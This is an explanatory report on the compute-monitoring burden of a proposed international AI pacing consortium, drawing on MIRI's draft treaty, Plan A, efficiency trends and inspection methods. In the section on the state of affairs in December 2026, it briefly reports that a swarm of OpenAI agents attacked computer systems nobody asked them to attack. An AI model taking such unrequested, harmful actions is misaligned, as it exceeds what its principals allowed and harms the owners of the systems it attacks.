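# Would monitoring an international limit on AI research have to grow without bound as chips become more energy-efficient?

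## What would an AI pacing consortium be, and why would it monitor chips?

An AI pacing consortium would be a group of states that jointly limits how fast AI capabilities advance and verifies that its members comply. No such group exists as of December 2026. Researchers have published at least two detailed designs for one, the heads of several AI companies have called for slower progress, and the United States and China have opened talks on AI risks.

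Under both designs, inspectors would track the specialised chips that developers use to build and run AI systems. These chips do more computation per kilowatt every year, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Critics conclude that inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller installations, and eventually ordinary computers. Some supporters of a consortium share this worry.

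### Compute and its units

Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI, counted in chips or in operations. The standard operation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. Dividing the total FLOP a job needs by the FLOP/s of the available machines gives the time the job will take.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the processing speed of one H100, a data-center chip from the American firm Nvidia. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give that speed as 990 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). They estimate that sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²²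 operations. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take about two years.

In training, developers set a model's internal numbers, called weights, by running the model over large amounts of data. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call training the most compute-intensive part of development. Inference is using the finished model to do work, often in many copies at once. The same chips can do both, so an inspector who counts the chips in a building still does not know what their owner is using them for.

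Energy efficiency is the number of operations a chip does per joule, or equivalently its FLOP/s per watt. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. A better algorithm reduces the FLOP a developer needs, whereas a more efficient chip leaves that number unchanged but requires a smaller power supply, less cooling and probably a smaller building, all of which might be visible to satellites or power companies. A legal limit in FLOP therefore keeps its meaning when chips become more efficient, but violators become harder to find.

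A declared site is a data center that its owner has reported to the inspectors. A hidden site is an unreported location with relevant hardware.

### Two designs

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a recommendation written as a story in which the American government makes only good decisions and every other government behaves plausibly, which includes cheating. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an outline by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the two great powers build a joint regime, the Consortium, without trusting each other.

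The two governments begin with the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories make them, mainly those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check that they do. Next, they look for chips already in use. The largest data centers are hard to hide because they draw as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the governments can trace most of the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that 1.5% would escape detection. The owners then move the chips into licensed data centers, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors may enter. Monitoring equipment there would let each government see what the other is doing. Alexander expects this equipment to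 take one or two years to prepare.

The Consortium then sets a capability ceiling, a limit on what AI systems may be able to do, regardless of how much compute was used to build them. The United States and China raise their ceilings at the same time and by the same amount, and private companies continue to train models and sell services below the ceiling. In the scenario, the ceiling rises quickly in the early 2030s, then stops in the middle of the decade at about the level of the most gifted humans, while people use systems at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Other countries accept the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the systems and a share of the wealth.

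The other design is a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff expect that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who drafted it, want to halt AI's advance for as long as it takes to make it safe, potentially for decades. The treaty would stop progress rather than slow it, but its inspections would be much like those of a pacing consortium. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body under it would run the inspections.

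The draft has compute thresholds, amounts of compute above which a rule applies or an activity is forbidden:

| Compute in one training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Prohibition |

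These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly to leave room for algorithmic progress. They would rather have limited capability directly, as Plan A does, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the treaty limits compute instead. The technical body could still authorise exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

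A limit on training would do little if people could train in secret, so the draft also restricts hardware. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. To stop people from splitting a large cluster into small ones, the draft also counts chips in different places as one group if their owner has networked them to work together. Governments would have 120 days to find and gather all chips in groups above that size. After that, they would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

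The two limits support each other. Somebody who kept just under the hardware limit would have to run the machines at full capacity for about two years to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. But that protection depends on 10²⁴ remaining a sensible threshold. If better methods made a model trained with 10²³ FLOP dangerous, the same person would need only about ten weeks. The drafters foresaw this, and would let the head of the technical body change the thresholds and the permitted cluster size immediately in an emergency. After thirty days, the change would need the Council's approval. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, to reduce the need to change the limits.

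### Where matters stand in December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, employees of AI companies called for a slowdown in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, linked to it in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of agents from OpenAI, a rival developer, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting.

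Amodei ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty, according to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. He thought the most feasible was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, followed by a "speed limit" on systems that improve themselves, and then a full pacing agreement. Only the last two would need anything like a pacing consortium. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the cooperation a slowdown requires was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

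OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made another proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to commit to common limits until they can better understand and monitor their models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he did not say what the first limit should be. Companies would make the commitment without the involvement of states.

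Governments have gone less far. After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "AI") and planned a channel for warnings about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought that a notification system might result but did not expect the two sides to discuss comprehensive governance. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, suspected that the September results were already close to the most the relationship would allow. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described somewhat wider aims. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state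 outlet Sputnik, quoted his hope to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on safety at a gathering of Pacific leaders, where Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance even with this agreement.

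Plan A requires the United States and China to run the chip supply together, but the two countries are becoming less cooperative on chips. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments' next chance to talk at the highest level is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

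The two governments are holding talks and have a planned warning channel and an understanding about weapons, but neither has announced a limit on the pace of AI research, a shared register of data centers or a right for the other side to inspect them. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to set up a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

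### Why the proposals fasten on chips

Building an AI system requires data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. A government could in principle slow the work by acting on any of these. Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for choosing compute, and most later proposals follow their reasoning.

The case for regulating chips starts from the fact that data, algorithms and finished models are information. Anybody who has a copy can make another at almost no cost, so it is hard for a government to restrict who has them. Chips are physical objects, and four properties make them easier to regulate. They are detectable, because training a leading model often takes thousands of them in a large data center that uses a lot of power. They are excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver them. They are quantifiable, because engineers know how fast each type runs and can add up the total.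 And a small number of firms dominate several steps of their production, including chip design, fabrication and the manufacture of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

The paper derives several possible government actions from this, including an international chip registry and changes to the overall pace of AI progress. Its authors disagreed about which of these would be desirable.

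The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, repeats the four properties and first adds another, that compute is necessary. The Board notes that the compute used to train the most advanced systems had doubled about every six months for a decade, and that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. It is more cautious about whether rival states could monitor each other with devices built into the chips. Some of the experts it consulted thought this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible.

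The case for monitoring chips is strong for today's largest training runs. It is weaker as a forecast, because two of the properties depend on scale. A dozen chips in an office are harder to detect than thousands in one building. Concentrated production helps inspectors follow new chips from the factory, but it helps much less once millions of small buyers own chips good enough for the restricted research. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic and hardware progress among the limits of their approach. They also advise governments to exclude small-scale compute from controls to protect privacy.

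### The scaling objection

That advice may be impossible to follow for long, and the argument to that effect is short:

1. A limit on AI research holds only if the monitors watch all the compute with which somebody could build a dangerous system.
2. The amount of hardware that suffices for a dangerous system shrinks every year, because chips and algorithms improve.
3. Therefore the monitors must watch smaller installations every year, and more of them.

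Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and infer that the smallest cluster worth monitoring must shrink at the same rate. If this goes on for long enough, the clusters in question will be ordinary computers. Alexander, discussing Plan A, similarly argues that once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, two governments that distrust each other can no longer make a deal, because either could be hiding a few scattered machines.

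The argument leaves some room for reply. "All the compute" is a demanding standard, and a consortium might survive missing a little. People can measure the rate of shrinkage and perhaps slow it. The conclusion about ordinary computers follows only if the consortium is still in force when the shrinkage gets that far, and the designers of Plan A hope to finish before then.

The monitoring burden is the number of sites, chips and people that inspectors must watch, plus the cost and intrusion of watching them. It could grow "without bound" in three different senses.

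One is that the cost would grow without limit, past whatever governments were willing to pay. The consortium would then fail for lack of money or inspectors, even if everyone still believed in it.

In a milder sense, monitoring grows without bound if its cost rises with the amount of hardware in the world. Twice as many data centers would need twice as many inspectors, with no upper limit, but the industry that could pay for them would have grown too. Aviation regulators face a similar burden. Growth of this kind does not, by itself, show that the scheme is unworkable.

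The remaining sense in which monitoring could grow is its reach into private life, and cost is a poor measure of that. A compulsory monitoring program on every laptop might cost very little per machine but would intrude on nearly everybody. Scher and colleagues are willing to ban whole lines of research, but they oppose monitoring consumer computers. They doubt that anyone could do it, and they think it would be wrong even if it worked.

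## How fast does the power needed for a given AI capability fall?

The power needed to train an AI system of fixed ability has probably fallen by a factor of four or more each year. Most of this fall comes from better algorithms and data, and the rest from better chips, but researchers disagree widely about how much algorithms and data contribute. In five years, a site that could train one of today's leading models would need 54 kilowatts on one estimate and less than two on another.

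### The power of a training run

Every operation in a training run costs energy. Let C be the number of operations the run needs, and e the number of operations the site does per joule when its chips work at full speed. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so let u be the share of peak speed they reach. If they draw full power while they wait, the run uses C / (e × u) joules. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing by the duration T in seconds gives the average power:

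P = C / (e × u × T)

More efficient hardware raises e, and algorithmic progress lowers C. The developer chooses T.

Recent leading models took about 10²⁶ operations to train, as Ostrovsky reported in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). Suppose a developer wants to train such a model in 90 days on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

1. Ninety days are 7.8 million seconds, so the site must do 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.
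2. At 40% of peak, it needs chips with a combined peak speed of 3.2 × 10¹⁹. One H100 does about 10¹⁵, so it needs about 32,000 of them.
3. An H100 draws 700 watts, but chips take only about 40% of the power in an AI data center, according to *AI energy use*, from the research institute Epoch AI. Cooling and other equipment use the rest. The site therefore draws about 1.75 kilowatts per chip.
4. The total is 56 megawatts.

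That is as much power as 47,000 average American households use. A developer would need less with newer chips or a longer run. Spread over two years, the same run would need only 7 megawatts.

The formula leaves out the research before the final run. At the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures, the final run used less than a quarter of the compute spent on research and development, and experiments and abandoned models used most of the rest. Someone who had to discover the methods in secret, rather than copying published ones, would therefore need several times the compute in the example.

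### What better chips contribute

The most quoted rate for hardware comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, efficiency doubles every two years. Epoch AI repeated the 40% figure in November 2026, in *What you need to know about AI chips*, but gave a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. The overview may have combined two different series, since Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite the same 2.7-year doubling time for graphics chips doing 32-bit arithmetic. The overview also compares two Nvidia chips, and the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much work per watt as the A100 of 2020. That is 32% a year, between the other two rates.

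The power used by the whole building matters more to inspectors than the power used by the chip. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) divided the peak speed of leading AI supercomputers by the power their data centers require, and found that this ratio improved by 1.34× a year between 2019 and 2025. Older figures for the most energy-efficient supercomputers imply 1.31× a year from 2013 to 2023. The examples below use 1.34×. Even if the true rate were 1.4×, the power needed after five years would be only about a fifth lower.

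Pilz and colleagues measured 16-bit arithmetic throughout. Developers have learned to use less precise numbers, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so efficiency in practice has risen somewhat faster than the trend they measured. This source of improvement is nearly used up, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

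### What better algorithms contribute

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly, by comparing how much compute went into models from different dates that do equally well on the same test.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year. Hardware efficiency would have improved 11-fold over the same period at the original pace of Moore's law, and the two gains multiply.

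The standard figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It concerns pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which later writers round to 3. MIRI's treaty drafters assume the same rate.

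More recent estimates are higher. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to find a way to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale, on which a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They then assumed that

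capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because each generation contains models of several sizes built in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

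Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because k is in an exponent. Using LLaMA 2 alone would give 4× a year, and using LLaMA 3.1 alone would give 20×. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, one of the treaty's drafters, gives the highest of the main estimates. For each of a series of scores on a widely used index, Scher found the least compute anyone had used to reach that score by each date between 2023 and 2025. He then fitted a line to those figures, without modelling how capability depends on compute. The compute needed fell 16× a year at the median, and about 60× a year in an average weighted by his own judgement of how much each score should count. Results for single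 scores ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year. Scher's overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2× and 200×.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the comments on Scher's post that the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered. He suspected that the result was due to a few models built with unusually wasteful amounts of compute, such as Grok 3. Scher removed the suspect models and got 16× and 44×, and Shah withdrew that point. Shah still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, but he agreed that 3× was too low. Scher predicted that the compute needed to reach one particular score would fall 20-fold in a year, and Shah predicted about 13-fold.

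#### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. The 3× figure covers only pre-training, and only up to 2023. Since then, developers have gained much from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Some of that gain only moves computation from training to use, since a reasoning model computes more each time somebody uses it.

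Another part comes from the difference between catching up to a capability and reaching it first. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has first reached it. Followers have an easier task because they know it can be done and can use distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

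The gains from better algorithms may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new designs and compared the compute they needed. Replacing the older LSTM design with a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the factor would be more than 20,000. Most of the total came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Improvements that work equally well at every scale added up to less than tenfold, according to a summary of the research on the Effective Altruism Forum.

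If that is right, small training runs have benefited much less than large ones, and the power needed for a given capability should fall more slowly as sites shrink. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms may have contributed less than hardware at 10¹⁶ operations. But their experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ comes from extending a line across five orders of magnitude. They also did not test better data or post-training. Epoch AI's essay attributes a large share of the progress to better data, since developers now filter their training text heavily and generate much of it with other models.

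*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by a self-described non-expert, disputes that training efficiency improves exponentially at all. It checks the claim against nanochat, a recent program that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 at 1/600 of the training cost. Over six or seven years, that means the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, including the fall in the price of computing. The comparison concerns a small model, so it may show the same dependence on scale.

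| Source | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× | Not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Model designs, extrapolated to 10²³ operations | 2.2× | Not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading language models, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× |
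| Epoch AI | One author's judgement, all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |

The rate that would apply to someone hiding from a pacing consortium depends on the capability they want. If licensed companies already sell it, they are catching up, and the high rates are relevant. If it is above the ceiling, nobody has built a system for them to distil. Epoch AI notes that, in general, distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with fewer resources but does not give access to higher levels. Rates from 3× to 10× therefore seem more reasonable for planning than 60×. The lower rates would no longer apply if a government built a stronger system under licence and its outputs or weights leaked.

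These rates are all from the past. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that algorithmic progress could become even faster once AI systems do much of the research. The scale argument suggests slower progress under a limit, since a consortium that stopped training runs from growing would also stop the gains that come from growth.

### The example five years later

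If only hardware improved, at 1.34× a year, the 56-megawatt site would need 13 megawatts after five years. Algorithmic progress of 3× a year would cut this by a further factor of 243, to 54 kilowatts, about as much as 45 American households use.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Power after five years | H100-equivalents after five years | Years until 16 H100-equivalents are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
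| None | 13 MW | 32,000 | Never |
| 3× | 54 kW | 130 | 6.9 |
| 6× | 1.7 kW | 4 | 4.2 |
| 10× | 130 W | 0.3 | 3.3 |

All rows assume a run of 90 days. At 20× a year, the same calculation gives 4 watts, less than an ordinary light bulb uses. This is better read as a sign that such a rate can't last five years than as a forecast.

Measured on a logarithmic scale, more energy-efficient chips account for 21% of the fall in power needed for a given AI capability if algorithms improve 3× a year, and 14% if they improve 6× a year. Chip efficiency is therefore a smaller cause of any growth in the monitoring burden than better algorithms are.

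The number of H100-equivalents does not change when chips become more efficient, because the unit measures speed. The last column shows when a 90-day run would fit under the draft treaty's limit for unregistered hardware. That takes almost seven years at 3× a year and just over three years at 10×.

### What the rule holds fixed

The smallest site that could break the rule shrinks at a rate that depends on the rule as much as on the technology. Let h and a be the factors by which hardware and algorithms improve each year. Let g be the factor by which the consortium raises its limit each year, measured by the compute today's methods would need to reach it. The power of that smallest site is then multiplied each year by g / (a × h).

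If the capability ceiling is fixed, g is 1 and the site shrinks at the full rate. If the limit is a fixed threshold in FLOP, only hardware improvements shrink the site. The systems that people may lawfully build under that threshold become more capable each year, so it amounts to a capability ceiling that rises at the speed of algorithmic progress, with g equal to a. If the consortium deliberately raises the ceiling, it can choose any value of g.

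The table starts from the 56-megawatt site and assumes that algorithms improve by 3× a year and hardware by 1.34×.

| Rule | Smallest site after five years | Most capable permitted system after five years |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP threshold stays at 10²⁶ | 13 MW | As if trained with 243 times today's compute |
| Capability ceiling stays fixed | 54 kW | The same as today |
| Ceiling doubles each year | 1.7 MW | As if trained with 32 times today's compute |
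| Ceiling quadruples each year | 55 MW | As if trained with about 1,000 times today's compute |

A ceiling that quadruples each year would rise more slowly than the frontier has been rising. According to Ostrovsky, the power that developers use to train a leading model has doubled about every year, on top of the gains in efficiency. If training runs have stayed about the same length, the frontier has been rising by about 8× a year on the same measure as the ceiling. A consortium could thus cut the pace of progress by a third, on a logarithmic scale, without having to look for smaller sites than before. If it slowed progress further, the sites it had to look for would shrink over time, and they would shrink faster under a greater slowdown.

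Plan A combines these cases. The relevant sites stay large while the plan's ceiling rises quickly. Once the ceiling stops rising, the sites would shrink by a factor of four or more each year, so their size would depend heavily on how long the stop lasts.

If officials lowered the FLOP limits in MIRI's treaty as fast as algorithms improved, they would in practice enforce a fixed capability ceiling, and the sites they needed to monitor would shrink just as fast. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must either keep increasing the amount of compute they monitor or monitor a large amount from the start. Starting with a large amount would spare the consortium repeated negotiations but impose the burden earlier.

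### The dispute over thresholds that decay

Regulators first used compute thresholds to flag large AI models, rather than to limit research. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above 10²⁵ pose systemic risks. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that such rules were shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also argued that regulators who rely on it overestimate how well anyone can predict what a model of a given size will do.

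In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute is a good first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, because regulators can measure it before a model exists and outsiders can verify it. They did not think a compute threshold should by itself determine what a developer must do, and they expected regulators to update it. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues took a similar position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre projected that as hardware and algorithms improve, many others will be able to afford capabilities that only the richest companies can afford at first.

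Developments since 2025 have mostly strengthened Hooker's case. Shah pointed out to Scher that with reasoning models, training compute is no longer a good measure of what a capability costs, because users can buy more capability when they run the model. Scher replied that the extra cost is usually too small to stop anybody who wants to do harm, and cited research in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. If he is right, the training threshold misses part of what makes a system dangerous, and that part costs little. Distillation creates a similar problem, because the smaller model's compute total leaves out the compute used for the larger model.

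Both sides accept that a fixed threshold loses its meaning, and defenders of thresholds propose revising it. This works well enough for a reporting rule, where a lower threshold means more companies have to report. But in a pacing consortium the threshold marks what is forbidden, so each reduction means monitors must search for smaller sites as well.

### Where the fall ends

Physics limits how far e can rise. Under Landauer's principle, the best-known bound, a computer at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for each bit it erases. An H100 uses enough energy on one 16-bit operation to erase about 250 million bits at that minimum. The operation itself needs to erase far fewer. If it erases a few thousand, about one for each transistor in a simple 16-bit multiplier, chips could still become around 50,000 times more efficient before they reached the bound.

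CMOS, the technology of nearly all current processors, would reach its efficiency limit much earlier. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that limit by multiplying the least energy that could reliably switch a transistor by the number of transistors that must switch for each operation, then adding the energy needed to charge the wires between them. Since most of these quantities are uncertain, they repeatedly drew values at random from plausible ranges. In the middle of the resulting distribution, efficiency stops improving at about 200 times the level of the H100, and one standard deviation either way gives 40 and 1,000 times. If efficiency improves by 1.34× a year, chips would reach 200 times the H100's level around 2040.

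That sets a minimum on the power needed to reach the fixed FLOP threshold in a given time. If cooling and other equipment improved in step with the chips, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would still need about 270 kilowatts, however long the consortium lasted. A run of the same length at the treaty's much lower threshold of 10²⁴ would need 2.7 kilowatts, as much as two or three households use.

The estimate leaves out other kinds of computer, such as analog and optical ones, and reversible computing, in which the machine avoids erasing information and recovers most of the energy it uses. Landauer's bound does not apply to reversible computing either, and *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes it as having no known classical limit on how little energy it can use. A commercial processor from 2012 used part of this idea to cut its energy use by 24%. A fully reversible computer suited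 to AI would require thoroughly redesigning the hardware, so reversible computing is more a reason for caution about forecasts beyond 2040 than a problem for the next decade.

Neither limit applies to C. Nobody has shown how few operations a developer would need to reach a given capability, and most of the fall in power has come from C. For a fixed capability ceiling, the best evidence of what is possible is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and in its first twenty years uses roughly a 35,000th of the energy of the example training run. Physics therefore allows a system with human abilities to learn and work on less power than a laptop charger supplies. This is not evidence that engineers can build such a system, or of when they might, because a brain is not a digital chip and starts learning with a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. But a consortium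 that held its ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans, as in Plan A, could not rely on physical limits to keep forbidden systems large enough to find.

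## What would inspectors have to measure at declared data centers?

Inspectors at a declared data center would have to establish how much computing its chips can do and what the owner uses them for. They could start counting chips now, but nobody has a proven way to check what the chips compute without seeing code and data that the owner wants to keep secret. More efficient chips mean fewer devices to inspect per unit of compute, but total compute has grown faster than chips have improved, so the work would still increase.

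### Electricity

A meter on a data center's grid connection can measure its power draw continuously without anyone touching the computers. A consortium could cap the megawatts a site may draw, or use the reading as evidence of whether the site complies with some other rule.

It makes a poor rule. Suppose the cap is 100 megawatts. With the H100s and building overheads assumed earlier, the site can run about 57,000 chips. If efficiency keeps improving by 1.34× a year and the owner keeps replacing old chips, the cap loosens every year unless officials revise it:

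| Years after the cap begins | H100-equivalents a 100 MW site can run | Cap that would hold compute constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57,000 | 100 MW |
| 1 | 77,000 | 75 MW |
| 3 | 137,000 | 42 MW |
| 5 | 247,000 | 23 MW |
| 10 | 1.1 million | 5.4 MW |

Better algorithms add to this effect. If they improve by 3× a year, the two trends together raise the capability possible under a fixed cap by about 4× a year. Members could agree in advance to lower the cap annually, but they would have to guess the rate of improvement. The cap would also reward owners for finding improvements that weaken it, including improvements to the rest of the site. An owner who raised the chips' share of the site's power from 40% to 60% through better cooling could run 50% more chips.

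Electricity readings are more useful as evidence, but only alongside a list of the chips. The 56-megawatt site from the earlier example would use about 121 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. The number of operations this represents depends on the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its Llama 3.1 model, while poorly tuned jobs may reach only 10% to 20%. If the chips are H100s drawing full power throughout, the reading is consistent with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 10% of peak speed and up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ at 50%.

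Rising efficiency also makes errors in the power reading more serious. A 1% error at this site is 560 kilowatts, enough to run 320 H100s today and about 1,400 H100-equivalents in five years.

Power readings might also help inspectors recognise the type of work, since different jobs draw power in different patterns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this difficult when a state is trying to cheat, because the state could disguise the pattern. It might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code to learn each permitted job's power pattern.

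### Chips and operations

Counting chips requires no new technology. Inspectors could visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. A more advanced method checks each chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and the method's weak point is that anyone who extracted this key could reply from somewhere else.

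A limit on the number of chips would also loosen as chips got faster. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of each chip in leading AI supercomputers rose about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2025. If that trend continues, 10,000 new chips five years from now could do the work of about 100,000 of today's chips. Inspectors can correct for this by limiting the chips' combined speed instead, measured in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents.

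But FLOP counts aren't comparable across number formats, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. The sixteen H100s that would need two years for 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit arithmetic would need only one in 8-bit. American export rules correct for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits.

Differences in chip design are harder to correct for. Most AI chips mainly multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. FuriosaAI's RNGD works on larger blocks of arithmetic and does more computation with each piece of data it fetches. Etched's Sohu has the operations of a transformer built into its circuits, so its work doesn't convert neatly into the multiplications that the usual count assumes. Even ordinary chips can do more useful work at the same rated speed. For example, Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform divides inference between two groups of chips, one for steps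 limited by memory and one for steps limited by arithmetic.

Inspectors would have to calculate the total FLOP of a training run, because no instrument measures it. The calculation uses the number of chips, their rated speed, the share of that speed they reached and the hours they ran. In "compute accounting", the owner keeps a register of every job, inspectors check samples of it, and the owner then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

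If the limit is low, inspectors would have to account for chip use very accurately. In 90 days, the 56-megawatt site's 32,000 chips provide 69 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the most the MIRI treaty would allow, takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed. Inspectors would therefore have to account for 99% of the site's chip-hours to rule out a single violation.

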